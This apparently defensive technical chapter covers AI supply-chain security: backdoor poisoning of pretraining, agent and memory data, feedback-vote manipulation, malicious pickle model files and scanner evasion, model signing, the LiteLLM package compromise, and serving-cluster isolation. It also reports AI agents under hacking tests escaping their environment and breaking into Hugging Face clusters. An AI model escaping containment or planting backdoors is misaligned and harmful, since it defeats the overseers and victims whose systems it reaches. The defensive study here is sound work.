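Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the instruction and safety training that a commercial model receives, or whether complicated behaviors need more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model Souly's team tested was much smaller than today's leading models. Their result therefore doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

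### Poisoning an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared in its input. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. Their experiment also included the later training, which used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

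Each agent had 32 attempts at every test prompt, and a prompt counted as a success if at least one attempt produced the command. The table shows the results at a poison rate of 0.1%.

| Model size | Trigger that can occur naturally in a request | Rare string the attacker must plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor persisted through clean training and was stronger in larger models. It had no noticeable effect on ordinary benchmark scores, with the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaging 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

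But in single runs of the largest model with the rare string as the trigger, cutting the poison from the full dose to 2,500 documents lowered the success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents to make models produce gibberish reliably. A behavior like this probably needs more poison than gibberish does, though the two experiments differ too much to establish a general rule. Hu and colleagues did not try lower doses with the natural trigger, which was far more effective at the full dose.

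### Getting poison into the training data

These experiments put the poison directly into the training data, but an outside attacker must first get it past a web crawler and several filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. When they simulated adding comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters of an open training dataset. The chance that a comment on a randomly chosen page reaches the training data is then

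$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000, which the researchers consider feasible with automated commenting. They may overestimate the risk, because they posted nothing on real websites and some sites block automated comments. Other developers' filters may also give different results.

They then tested the effect of such comments, using text that favored one company over a competitor. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favored company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Clean instruction training reduced this gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Larger models kept less of the effect, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The difference may come from the trigger, since a general preference is like $a$ in the toy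 model, which ordinary training corrects, while a triggered behavior is more like $b$.

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments before training, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. They could also compare a page with an earlier copy and treat newly added comments as suspicious. Developers would lose some useful material this way, since many good answers to technical questions are comments.

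Filtering alone is a weak defense if a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model. If an attacker needs 250 documents and submits 2,500, a filter that removes 90% of them still lets 250 through.

### Expired domains and the hash check

Attackers can poison some datasets more reliably. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, so the images can change after the curator has made the list. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some of the addresses belong to expired domains, which anyone can buy. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images.

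The researchers bought a few such domains and recorded who requested images from them, but served no poisoned ones. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images. A model trained on the altered dataset misclassified a chosen image in the intended way 60% of the time. They searched for signs that someone had already used the method and found none.

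Hashes defend against this attack. The curator computes a SHA-256 hash of each image at collection and publishes it with the image's address. The downloader hashes each image it receives and discards any whose hash does not match. An attacker who buys the domain cannot make a different image with the same hash. The maintainers of six of the datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted them, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download program.

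The check also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or compress their pictures. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those had the same hash, so a downloader that enforced the check would have discarded 62% of the available images. A *perceptual hash*, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but attackers can design images to fool it.

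### What a hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that data hasn't changed since the hash was computed, but it doesn't show that the data was harmless then. Suppose a hospital buys 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from a vendor. On Monday, one of the vendor's labelers slips in 300 poisoned pairs. On Tuesday, the vendor computes the file's hash and signs it. On Wednesday, the hospital downloads the file, finds that the hash matches and the signature is valid, and accepts the file. The check worked correctly, since nobody changed the file after Tuesday, but the hospital still received the poisoned pairs.

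The timing of the hash matters for web datasets too, because domains can expire between collection and release. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought expired domains holding 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. A curator who waits until release and hashes a fresh download may record an attacker's images as the correct ones.

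The joint guidance *AI Data Security* (NSA, May 2025) combines hashes with *provenance records*, which show where each piece of data came from and what happened to it. The agencies recommend a signed ledger that accepts new entries but no edits. Whoever changes a data item signs the new version, and the old one stays in the record. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate and stops if the check fails.

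Provenance records are most useful after something goes wrong. If the vendor later discovers what its labeler did, the hospital can look up that person's other contributions and every model trained on them. Without such records, the hospital might have to discard the whole dataset and every model trained on it.

*Quarantine* gives people time to find problems before training. New data goes into a holding area that the training program cannot read, as with the data contractor's permissions described earlier. NSA and its partners want organizations to check data before taking it in and to store nothing suspicious. They also want curators to remove changed items or flag them for review.

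Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a known schedule, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, leaving editors too little time to revert the change. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English articles could be poisoned this way. Editors revert about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so holding each copy for a day and then applying their corrections would remove most of the poison. It would not remove subtle edits that no editor recognizes as malicious.

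CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guide to defense contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Later research casts doubt on the guide's advice to add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. Souly and colleagues found that a hundred times as much clean data barely weakened a backdoor in fine-tuning, and Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can even strengthen one.

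The agencies also advise operators to suspect an attack when a model's performance changes abruptly, and ordinary drift when it changes slowly. A well-made backdoor causes neither kind of change, because it affects performance only when the trigger appears. The agencies call filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor" and say that prescribing exact methods is impractical.

### Screening fine-tuning uploads

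A fine-tuning API lets customers change a model's weights directly, so the provider keeps each customer's changes separate. Each job produces either a separate copy of the model or a small file of extra weights that the serving machine combines with the shared ones for that customer only. This takes more storage and makes serving more complicated, but it limits the effects of a poisoned upload to the customer who submitted it and that customer's users.

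The provider still has to consider what the customer's copy of the model can do. The customer may be trying to remove the model's refusals, or may have unknowingly collected poisoned data. The provider can screen the data before training, test the model afterward, or do both.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that examines the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of honest fine-tuning jobs, it catches 50% of malicious ones. As with the account detectors, most alarms will be false if malicious jobs are rare, so the agent is better suited to choosing jobs for human review than to banning customers automatically. Clarke and colleagues' result is a reason to check the finished model as well as the data, because the danger may lie in the combination of examples.

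### Weighting and delaying feedback

Ratings affect everyone if the provider uses them to train the shared model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta trained its AI chatbot using the "Love" reactions that users could give its answers. The developers used a million examples to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts whether an answer will receive a "Love" reaction, and then trained the chatbot to score well on it. They tried to filter out examples that rewarded unsafe answers, but this helped only marginally, so they did no major filtering and kept the adversarial examples.

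*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user with no special access, using only prompts and votes, can change how a feedback-trained model behaves for all its users. The attack made models state invented facts, write less secure code and report false financial news, so votes can change a model's factual claims as well as its tone.

One protection is to give user ratings less influence over training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving chatbots in production, reports that models that predict user ratings were unsuitable as a direct training target. For example, users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, which rewarded flattery and goodbyes. The developers instead generated several answers to each prompt and used predicted ratings as one of several scores for choosing which to train on. They did this to improve quality,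 but it should also limit an attacker's influence, because predicted ratings are only one of the scores.

A provider can also cap how many votes it counts from each account. As with rate limits, an attacker with many accounts can get around the cap, so it should also apply to groups of linked accounts.

Delaying the use of votes in training adds further protection. If the provider holds votes for a month, it can discard those from accounts it bans in the meantime, but the model also learns more slowly from honest complaints. NSA and its partners recommend validating the model every time new data or user feedback goes into it, and protecting that feedback as carefully as the original training data.

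### Testing before release

Before releasing updated weights, a provider can compare the new model with the old one on a fixed set of questions. This should reveal broad damage, such as wrong answers on a whole topic or answers that help with crimes when the old model refused. If the new model fails this test, the provider keeps the old one in service and looks for the data that caused the failure.

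Such tests rarely find a backdoor, because the tester has to guess the trigger. Even a two-word trigger from a 50,000-word vocabulary has 2.5 billion possible combinations. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* argues for inspecting the weights instead, which is possible for a provider but not for an API customer. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them. Whatever the trigger was, the agent must eventually issue a command, which the system can block or ask a person to approve.

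### Retrieval databases

A model with a retrieval database looks up documents before it answers. The system turns each document into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It does the same with the question, finds the closest documents and adds them to the prompt. *The Price of Safety* (2026) notes that retrieval from an agent's memory, which works the same way, ranks entries by similarity and never checks whether they can be trusted. A convincing false entry can therefore rank as high as a true one.

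Write permissions are the most direct control. If a company's assistant answers questions about expenses, only the finance team should be able to change the documents it uses to answer them. Companies often grant wider access by accident. For example, an assistant that automatically indexes a shared inbox gives write access to anyone who knows the email address. The company could keep the inbox in a separate collection that the assistant searches only for questions about email. A stranger's message would then not change the assistant's answers about expenses.

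Each customer should also have a separate database, or the system should check permissions on every search. Keeping old versions of documents makes repair easy, because an administrator can restore an earlier version without changing the model.

### Memory that outlasts a session

Memory is harder to control because the agent itself writes to it. An agent may read a web page on Monday, save a note about it, and use the note on Friday in an unrelated task. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes planting a falsehood in memory as lying to an agent durably, because once the agent accepts the falsehood, it returns in every later session that matches it.

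*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites an earlier attack that planted false memories over 95% of the time, but notes that the tests mostly used idealized conditions, so the danger to deployed agents is uncertain. The danger also depends on how freely an agent saves and recalls information. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that the settings that help agents most with long tasks also expose them most to poisoning, and that defenses against prompt injection only partly address the problem.

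A filter can check each note before the agent saves it, which works best against obvious tampering. *MemPoison* (2026), which tested many models and memory systems, reports that such filters are much less effective against less direct attacks. A false delivery address, for example, looks like any other address, so it contains nothing for the filter to detect.

The system can instead consider the source when it recalls a note. *Utility Under Attack* tested a score that adds a bonus for trusted sources to text similarity, and the result was statistically indistinguishable from no defense. An invented example shows why the bonus is hard to set. If a false email matches a question with a similarity of 0.90 and the user's own correct note matches with 0.75, the note needs a bonus above 0.15 to rank first. But with a bonus of 0.16, an irrelevant note at 0.60 also outranks a useful email at 0.74,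 and a larger bonus would push more useful emails below irrelevant notes. The paper proposes reserving some places in the prompt for trusted sources but does not implement this.

Any defense based on where data came from must keep track of the source, and agents easily lose it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an agent summarizes a web page and saves the summary, which then looks like the agent's own knowledge. The remedy is to label the note with its origin when the agent writes it and copy that label to everything derived from the note. A summary of an untrusted page would remain untrusted however often the agent rewrote it, and the system could refuse to send a payment based on it.

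Strict labels would make agents less useful, because much of the information they need comes from unverified pages and emails. A sensible compromise is to let an agent use untrusted notes to answer questions but require the user's confirmation before it acts on them. The labels also make repair possible. When someone finds a poisoned page, the system can search for its label and delete every note that came from it, even those that no longer contain the original wording.

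## Verifying model files and software before they run

A company that downloads a finished model had no control over who wrote to its training data, so it can only check the model's files and the software that will run them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates two dangers in the files. A model file may contain ordinary malware, a program that runs as soon as someone loads the file. Or the file may load safely but have a backdoor in its weights. A malware scanner can find the program but not the backdoor, because the weights are only numbers.

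### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, the most popular software for training models, adopted it for model files. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out in order. Most instructions are harmless, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. But one kind imports any Python function by name, and another calls that function with values stored in the file.

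Model files can contain instructions that call functions when the file is loaded. A legitimate file might call the function that arranges a list of numbers into a table of weights, but an attacker can make the file call the function that passes commands to the operating system. The command then runs with all the permissions of the person or program that loaded the file, before anyone has sent the model a prompt.

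The *safetensors* format, which the model-sharing site Hugging Face released in 2022, removes this danger. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that the format stores only weight values. It has no instruction for importing or calling a function, and it has undergone independent security audits.

Safetensors does not prevent backdoors, because a safetensors file can contain poisoned weights. It also does not protect against other files in the same download. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle version for older software, and some fine-tuned models come with a pickle file of training settings. A company should therefore download only the files it needs and set its software to reject pickle files.

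Pickle seems to be becoming less common among new models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. The second sample leaves out older models, many of which people still use.

For models available only as pickle files, PyTorch has a restricted loader that runs only functions on an approved list. It has been the default since version 2.6, but it blocks some harmless models. In a sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% had at least one model the loader would reject. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models will load.

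### How common malicious models are

*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites two searches of public models. One found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 (0.012%), and the other found 14 among 12,793 (0.11%). According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), Hugging Face had 2.7 million models in April 2026. At those rates, about 300 to 3,000 of them would have been malicious, though the site may have removed some.

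These counts include only what the detectors could recognize. ModelTracer, the tool behind the higher rate, loads a model and monitors what the model does. It missed 40 of the 84 malicious files that Kellas and colleagues tested it on, partly because it does not flag reading or writing files as suspicious. The true rate could therefore be nearly twice the rate it found.

Hugging Face's own warnings are also unreliable. Its scanner had labeled 21 of the files in Qin and colleagues' sample "unsafe", and all 21 were harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used a suspicious-looking function for a legitimate purpose. The researchers also inspected 685 files that had no scan result and found nothing malicious. They did not inspect the 8,838 files that the scanner had labeled "safe" or "caution".

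### What scanners miss

Most scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and compare the functions it names with a list. A denylist of dangerous functions misses any that its author didn't think of, while an allowlist of safe functions flags every harmless one it leaves out. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, instead has a language model judge how the file uses each function. They compared it with three older scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files:

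| Scanner | Method | Files it could read | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan (used by Hugging Face) | Both lists | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Language model | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only files that the scanner could read, so they overstate how well the older scanners perform. Seven malicious files had their pickle data in unusual packaging, and none of the older scanners could read them. A company should treat a file its scanner can't read as having failed the scan.

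DITTO's results depend on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, all of them demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this once, and DITTO still detected the attack, but they call the test preliminary.

As with the account detectors, most alarms would be false. Suppose a company scans 10,000 pickle files, of which 11 are malicious, in line with the higher of the two rates above. At their respective false-alarm rates, PickleScan would flag about 2,870 harmless files and DITTO about 70. Engineers who had to review all the files PickleScan flagged would probably start approving them without looking.

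Attackers can also design files to get past scanners. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found 133 functions in common Python libraries that an attacker could misuse, and even the best scanner missed 89% of them. Pradhan and colleagues report that one of their attacks evaded detection 63% of the time across ten scanners. They also claim to be the first to get past PyTorch's restricted loader, which had blocked all 84 malicious files in Kellas and colleagues' test. Qin and colleagues knew of no way around the loader's approved list. If the claim is correct, the loader reduces the risk but does not remove it.

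Refusing pickle files is safer than scanning them. If a model is available only as a pickle file, the company can load it once on a disposable machine with no network connection or credentials, save the weights as safetensors, and keep only the new file. This removes any malicious code in the pickle file but preserves any backdoor in the weights.

### Signing a model

Nobody can tell from a file of weights whether someone has altered it. Google (2025) therefore recommends that publishers sign their models, so that users can check where a model came from and whether it has changed since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool for this in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, describe it as working with any file format and models of any size. A publisher and a user follow four steps:

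1. **Hash the files.** The publisher's tool computes a hash of each file and lists it beside the file's path.
2. **Sign the list.** The publisher signs it with a private key, which only the publisher holds.
3. **Publish the record.** If the publisher uses Sigstore, a public signing service, the signing event goes into a public log that accepts new entries but no edits.
4. **Verify before loading.** The user's tool checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the signed list.

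If $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are the files and $H$ is the hash function, the publisher computes

$$M = \big((\text{path}_1, H(f_1)), \dots, (\text{path}_n, H(f_n))\big), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(M)$$

where $sk$ is the private key, $M$ is the list and $\sigma$ is the signature. Changing any file changes its hash, and changing the list to match invalidates the signature.

One signature covers the whole model. NVIDIA, which signs each version of its models this way, says this lets users verify the weights, configuration and tokenizer (the part that cuts text into tokens) as a unit. Otherwise an attacker could replace the configuration file and leave the weights alone.

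The user also has to check who signed the model, because an attacker can alter a model and sign it under another name. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore requires the signer's expected identity. If a thief signs something with the publisher's stolen credentials, the public log records the signature, but the publisher has to monitor the log to notice it.

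### When the signer's own system is compromised

Suppose a developer finishes training a model at 2:00 and signs it at 2:20. At 2:10, an intruder on the build machine replaces the weights with a backdoored version. The signing tool hashes and signs the intruder's file, and the log records a genuine signature from the developer. Every user's signature check then succeeds, as the hospital's check did with its poisoned dataset.

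The developer can close this gap by having the training program hash the weights as it saves them and send the hash to a separate signing machine, which signs only a file with the same hash. The intruder would then have to alter the model during training or take over both machines.

A second team can check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and confirming that the result is identical. This rarely works for a large model, because repeating the training is expensive and small random differences between runs produce different weights. The developer must therefore rely mostly on protecting the build system and recording the data, code and machines used in training.

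### The LiteLLM compromise

A company also has to trust the software that runs or connects to its models. LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that gives programs one interface to many providers' models. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* reports that the library is downloaded about 97 million times a month. On 24 March 2026, a group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI.

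According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, the attackers got in because a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used, exposed a token for publishing new versions of LiteLLM. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* dates the first malicious version to 10:39 UTC and the second to 10:52.

The first version, 1.82.7, ran its malicious code only when a program imported the affected part of the library. Installing the second, 1.82.8, was enough to run the code (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). The code searched the machine for private keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, then sent them to the attackers. Because LiteLLM connects to several AI providers, machines that use it are also likely to hold API keys for those services.

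Researchers discovered the attack at 11:48, only because the malware had a bug. The malware kept starting copies of itself until the machine crashed, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*. PyPI blocked the package within hours. Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The extent of the damage is uncertain. LiteLLM is usually downloaded about 135,000 times an hour, so many machines could have received a malicious version, but some of those downloads would have been of older versions. Comparitech reports that about 500,000 credentials are believed to have been stolen, but it does not give a confirmed count.

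VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials* reports that the malware was only in the packages on PyPI, so reading LiteLLM's public source code would not have revealed it. A company can protect itself by *pinning* its software, which means listing the exact version and hash of every package so that the installer rejects anything else. It can also wait a few days before accepting new versions. Either measure would have kept out the two malicious versions, but waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so the company needs a way to make exceptions.

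A signature might have stopped the attack if the attackers had only the publishing token and users had checked that packages were signed with a separate key, but not if the attackers controlled the system that built and signed the packages. The use of Trivy in the attack also shows that a security scanner should have only the permissions it needs and no access to publishing tokens.

### From download to production

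Suppose an insurance company wants to use an open-weight agent that reads claims and looks up customers' policies. Like new training data, the agent's files first go into quarantine, out of reach of the machines that will use them. There, a program checks the signature, records the source and version, and deletes files the company doesn't need. Software packages go through the same process. A scanner then rejects any pickle files and looks for known malware.

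Next, the company tests the agent on an isolated machine with invented customers and fake credentials. It compares the agent's answers with those of the model it already uses and records every action the agent takes. It should also vary conditions such as the date. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that behaved normally but also sent out credentials when the system date was in 2026, so a test in December 2025 would have missed the problem unless the clock had been set forward.

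A second person then approves the release. That person should check that the file going into production has the same hash as the file the company tested, in case someone has replaced it since.

In a staged release, the new agent handles a small share of requests before it handles all of them. This reveals common faults, but rarely a backdoor. Suppose the company receives 100,000 requests a day, and on average one in 100,000 contains the backdoor's trigger. A trial on 1% of the traffic has about a 1% chance per day of including the trigger, by the same formula as pass@k. At full release, the chance is 63% per day.

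Monitoring therefore has to continue after release. The company can check whether each action fits the task and stop an agent that, for example, tries to send a password while summarizing a claim. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* stresses that this works only if the company keeps its logs outside the agent's control.

The company should keep the previous version's weights, configuration and software together so that it can roll back quickly if something goes wrong. Restoring the weights alone may not be enough, because an attacker may have changed the agent's memory, prompts or plugins instead. Rolling back also can't undo a theft, so the company must replace any credentials the agent could have reached.

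| Step | Malicious code in a file or package | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and signature check | Catches changes made after signing | Catches changes made after signing |
| File scan | Catches many known methods | Catches nothing |
| Behavioral tests | Catch code that acts during the test | Catch it only if a test contains the trigger |
| Approval | Catches a file swapped after testing | Catches a file swapped after testing |
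| Staged release | Limits the number of machines affected | Limits the number of requests affected |
| Monitoring | Can catch unusual connections | Can catch harmful actions |
| Rollback | Removes the code but does not recover stolen data | Removes the backdoor if the old weights are clean |

### Why tests cannot prove that a backdoor is absent

If a model passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests, a company can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.03% of similar prompts. But an attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs in such prompts.

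No practical test that only sends queries can distinguish certain backdoored models from clean ones. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) summarizes a proof of this by Goldwasser and colleagues. The attacker builds a digital signature check into the model, which misbehaves only when the input contains a valid signature. Finding such an input without the attacker's private key would require forging a signature, which is infeasible.

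Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that remain hidden from someone who can read every weight, but only for simple networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that their proof covers networks with one layer of random weights drawn from a known distribution, which does not describe an ordinary trained model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a different construction that no algorithm can detect, however much computing power it has.

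These results rule out a test that works on every model, but not every backdoor is well hidden. Attackers who simply fine-tune a model on poisoned examples often leave traces.

### What current detectors find

Microsoft's scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that poisoned them. The scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then generates text that often includes poisoned training examples. The scanner does this with 510 different settings and looks for phrases that recur.

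The scanner then tests each phrase as a possible trigger by adding it to ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the output very different and more predictable, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Finding part of a trigger is often enough. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

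*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Microsoft says the scanner works less well when a trigger can lead to many different outputs, such as insecure code. The scanner also needs access to the model's weights.

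*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) casts doubt on how often models output their poisoned examples. It tested a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter, and only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor. The test used one setting instead of 510, and the trigger was a style of writing, not a fixed phrase. The result still suggests that the scanner would do worse on triggers that have no exact wording for the model to memorize.

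Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a defender has to know what the attacker wanted to find a backdoor, because models contain many harmless behaviors that resemble backdoors. For example, a model may reply in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". The researchers trained a few hundred backdoored models and tried to recover the triggers, given the intended behavior. Two methods that search for prompts causing that behavior never found the planted trigger, only other prompts with the same effect. Another method, which also measured how sharply each token disturbed the relevant weights, found the trigger 42% of the time.

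Other detectors look for signs of tampering in the weights. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares a suspect model with a clean copy and flags unusually large differences. This is practical for a modified version of a public model, but not when the original is unavailable or may itself contain the backdoor. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports that language models and a simpler statistical detector could identify tampered weights without a clean copy. The test used 114 models altered by one method and 103 unaltered ones, so it does not establish how well either detector would detect tampering done by other methods.

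Poisoned weights are still hard to repair after a backdoor is found. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training against the bad behavior made the backdoors harder to detect.

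## Isolating the serving environment to limit lateral movement

Some malicious files and packages will pass every check before release, and the serving software may have its own flaws. If an intruder uses one of these to run commands inside a *container* (a packaged program that shares its machine's operating system with other containers), the harm depends on what that container can reach.

### What one container can reach

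An intruder inside the container can reach the model it serves, the customers' requests, and any passwords or keys that engineers left in its settings. Cloud companies also run a *metadata service*, an internal address where a machine can collect temporary credentials for itself. If the container can reach that address, the intruder can act as the machine running the container, which usually has wider permissions.

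Providers typically run many machines as a *cluster* under one control system, often Kubernetes, which decides where each container runs and supplies it with secrets. An administrator of that system can start a program on any machine in the cluster. An intruder may also find shared storage that holds other customers' models, the registry that machines load their software from, and the network where the provider trains its next model.

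A hypothetical provider serves 40 customers' models from five machines, each running eight containers with one model per container. Its 50 assets are these 40 containers and ten shared systems: the cluster's control system, a software registry, a key vault, three log stores and four stores of training data.

Suppose all 40 containers share one service account. Engineers gave it administrator rights during a rushed launch and never removed them. The network is flat, so any machine can connect to any other. An intruder in one container can therefore reach all 50 assets.

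Suppose each container has its own account, which can read one model and add entries to one log store but not read them. The provider also uses *segmentation*, in which firewalls divide the network into zones for serving, management, logging and training, and block every connection between zones that the engineers have not approved. An intruder who takes over one container can then read only the model in it.

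| Asset | Broad account, flat network | Scoped accounts, separate zones | Same, but intruder controls the machine | Same, but intruder controls the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' models (40) | 40 | 1 | 8 | 40 |
| Control system (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Software registry (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Key vault (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log stores (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training-data stores (4) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
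| Total (50) | 50 | 1 | 8 | 42 |

The last two columns assume that a further barrier fails. An intruder who breaks out of the container also gets the seven neighboring models. One who takes over the control system can use every serving account, but the vault, logs and training data remain out of reach as long as the cluster's administrators cannot change the firewalls. The numbers are invented, and a small customer's model counts the same as a whole store of training data.

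In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The attack involved both narrow and broad credentials. According to OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report*, one agent obtained temporary credentials for a single worker machine. These credentials let it read information about that machine and its container, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

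Another agent had a different worker's account, which could read a secret belonging to the tool that managed access to Hugging Face's clusters. With that secret, the agent could list about 54 Kubernetes destinations and view one cluster as an administrator. The agents went from running code in one worker container to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

### Containers, virtual machines and separate hardware

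All the containers on a machine use the same *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A kernel flaw can therefore let an intruder in one container take over all of them. A *hardened* container still uses the shared kernel, but engineers have limited what the container can do by removing its administrator rights, making its files read-only and blocking kernel functions that its program doesn't need. A *virtual machine* has its own kernel and shares only the hardware and the *hypervisor*, the program that divides the physical machine.

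| Barrier | What neighbors share | Main cost | A flaw that crossed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Kernel, drivers and hardware | Very little | A Linux kernel flaw that agents used at OpenAI in July 2026 |
| Hardened container | The same, with fewer kernel functions exposed | Engineering time, and some software stops working | Probably the NVIDIA flaws described below |
| Virtual machine | Hypervisor and hardware | Extra memory, slower starts, harder GPU setup | VENOM (2015), a flaw in software that imitated a floppy drive |
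| Separate machine | Network and shared services | Idle hardware | The shared package store in the July 2026 breach |

Separate hardware costs the most when customers are small. The provider in the example would need 40 machines instead of five, and most of them would be nearly idle. Separate hardware adds almost no cost for a customer whose model already fills a whole machine.

Containers that run AI models have an extra weak point because they need access to the machine's GPUs. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides this access by running a privileged helper program on the machine itself whenever a container starts. *NVIDIAScape*, published by the cloud security company Wiz in July 2025, showed that the helper accepted settings from the container's own files. Anyone who could supply a container could therefore take over the machine, along with the models and data of every other customer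 on it. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025). Wiz had found a similar flaw in the toolkit the year before.

Hardening the container would probably not have helped, since the vulnerable program ran outside it. Keeping the machine off the public internet doesn't help either, because the attack arrives with the container. NVIDIA published its security bulletin 59 days after it received the report, and until then operators had no official fix to install, so only a second barrier could have protected them.

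Wiz recommends never relying on containers alone to separate customers and adding at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization. Wiz sells cloud security, but its argument is sound. If each customer's containers run in a separate virtual machine, an intruder who exploits the NVIDIA toolkit gains control of that virtual machine but does not reach other customers. NSA and its partners accept either hardened containers or virtual machines in their 2024 guidance. For a service that runs code from strangers, the NVIDIA flaws are a strong reason to choose virtual machines.

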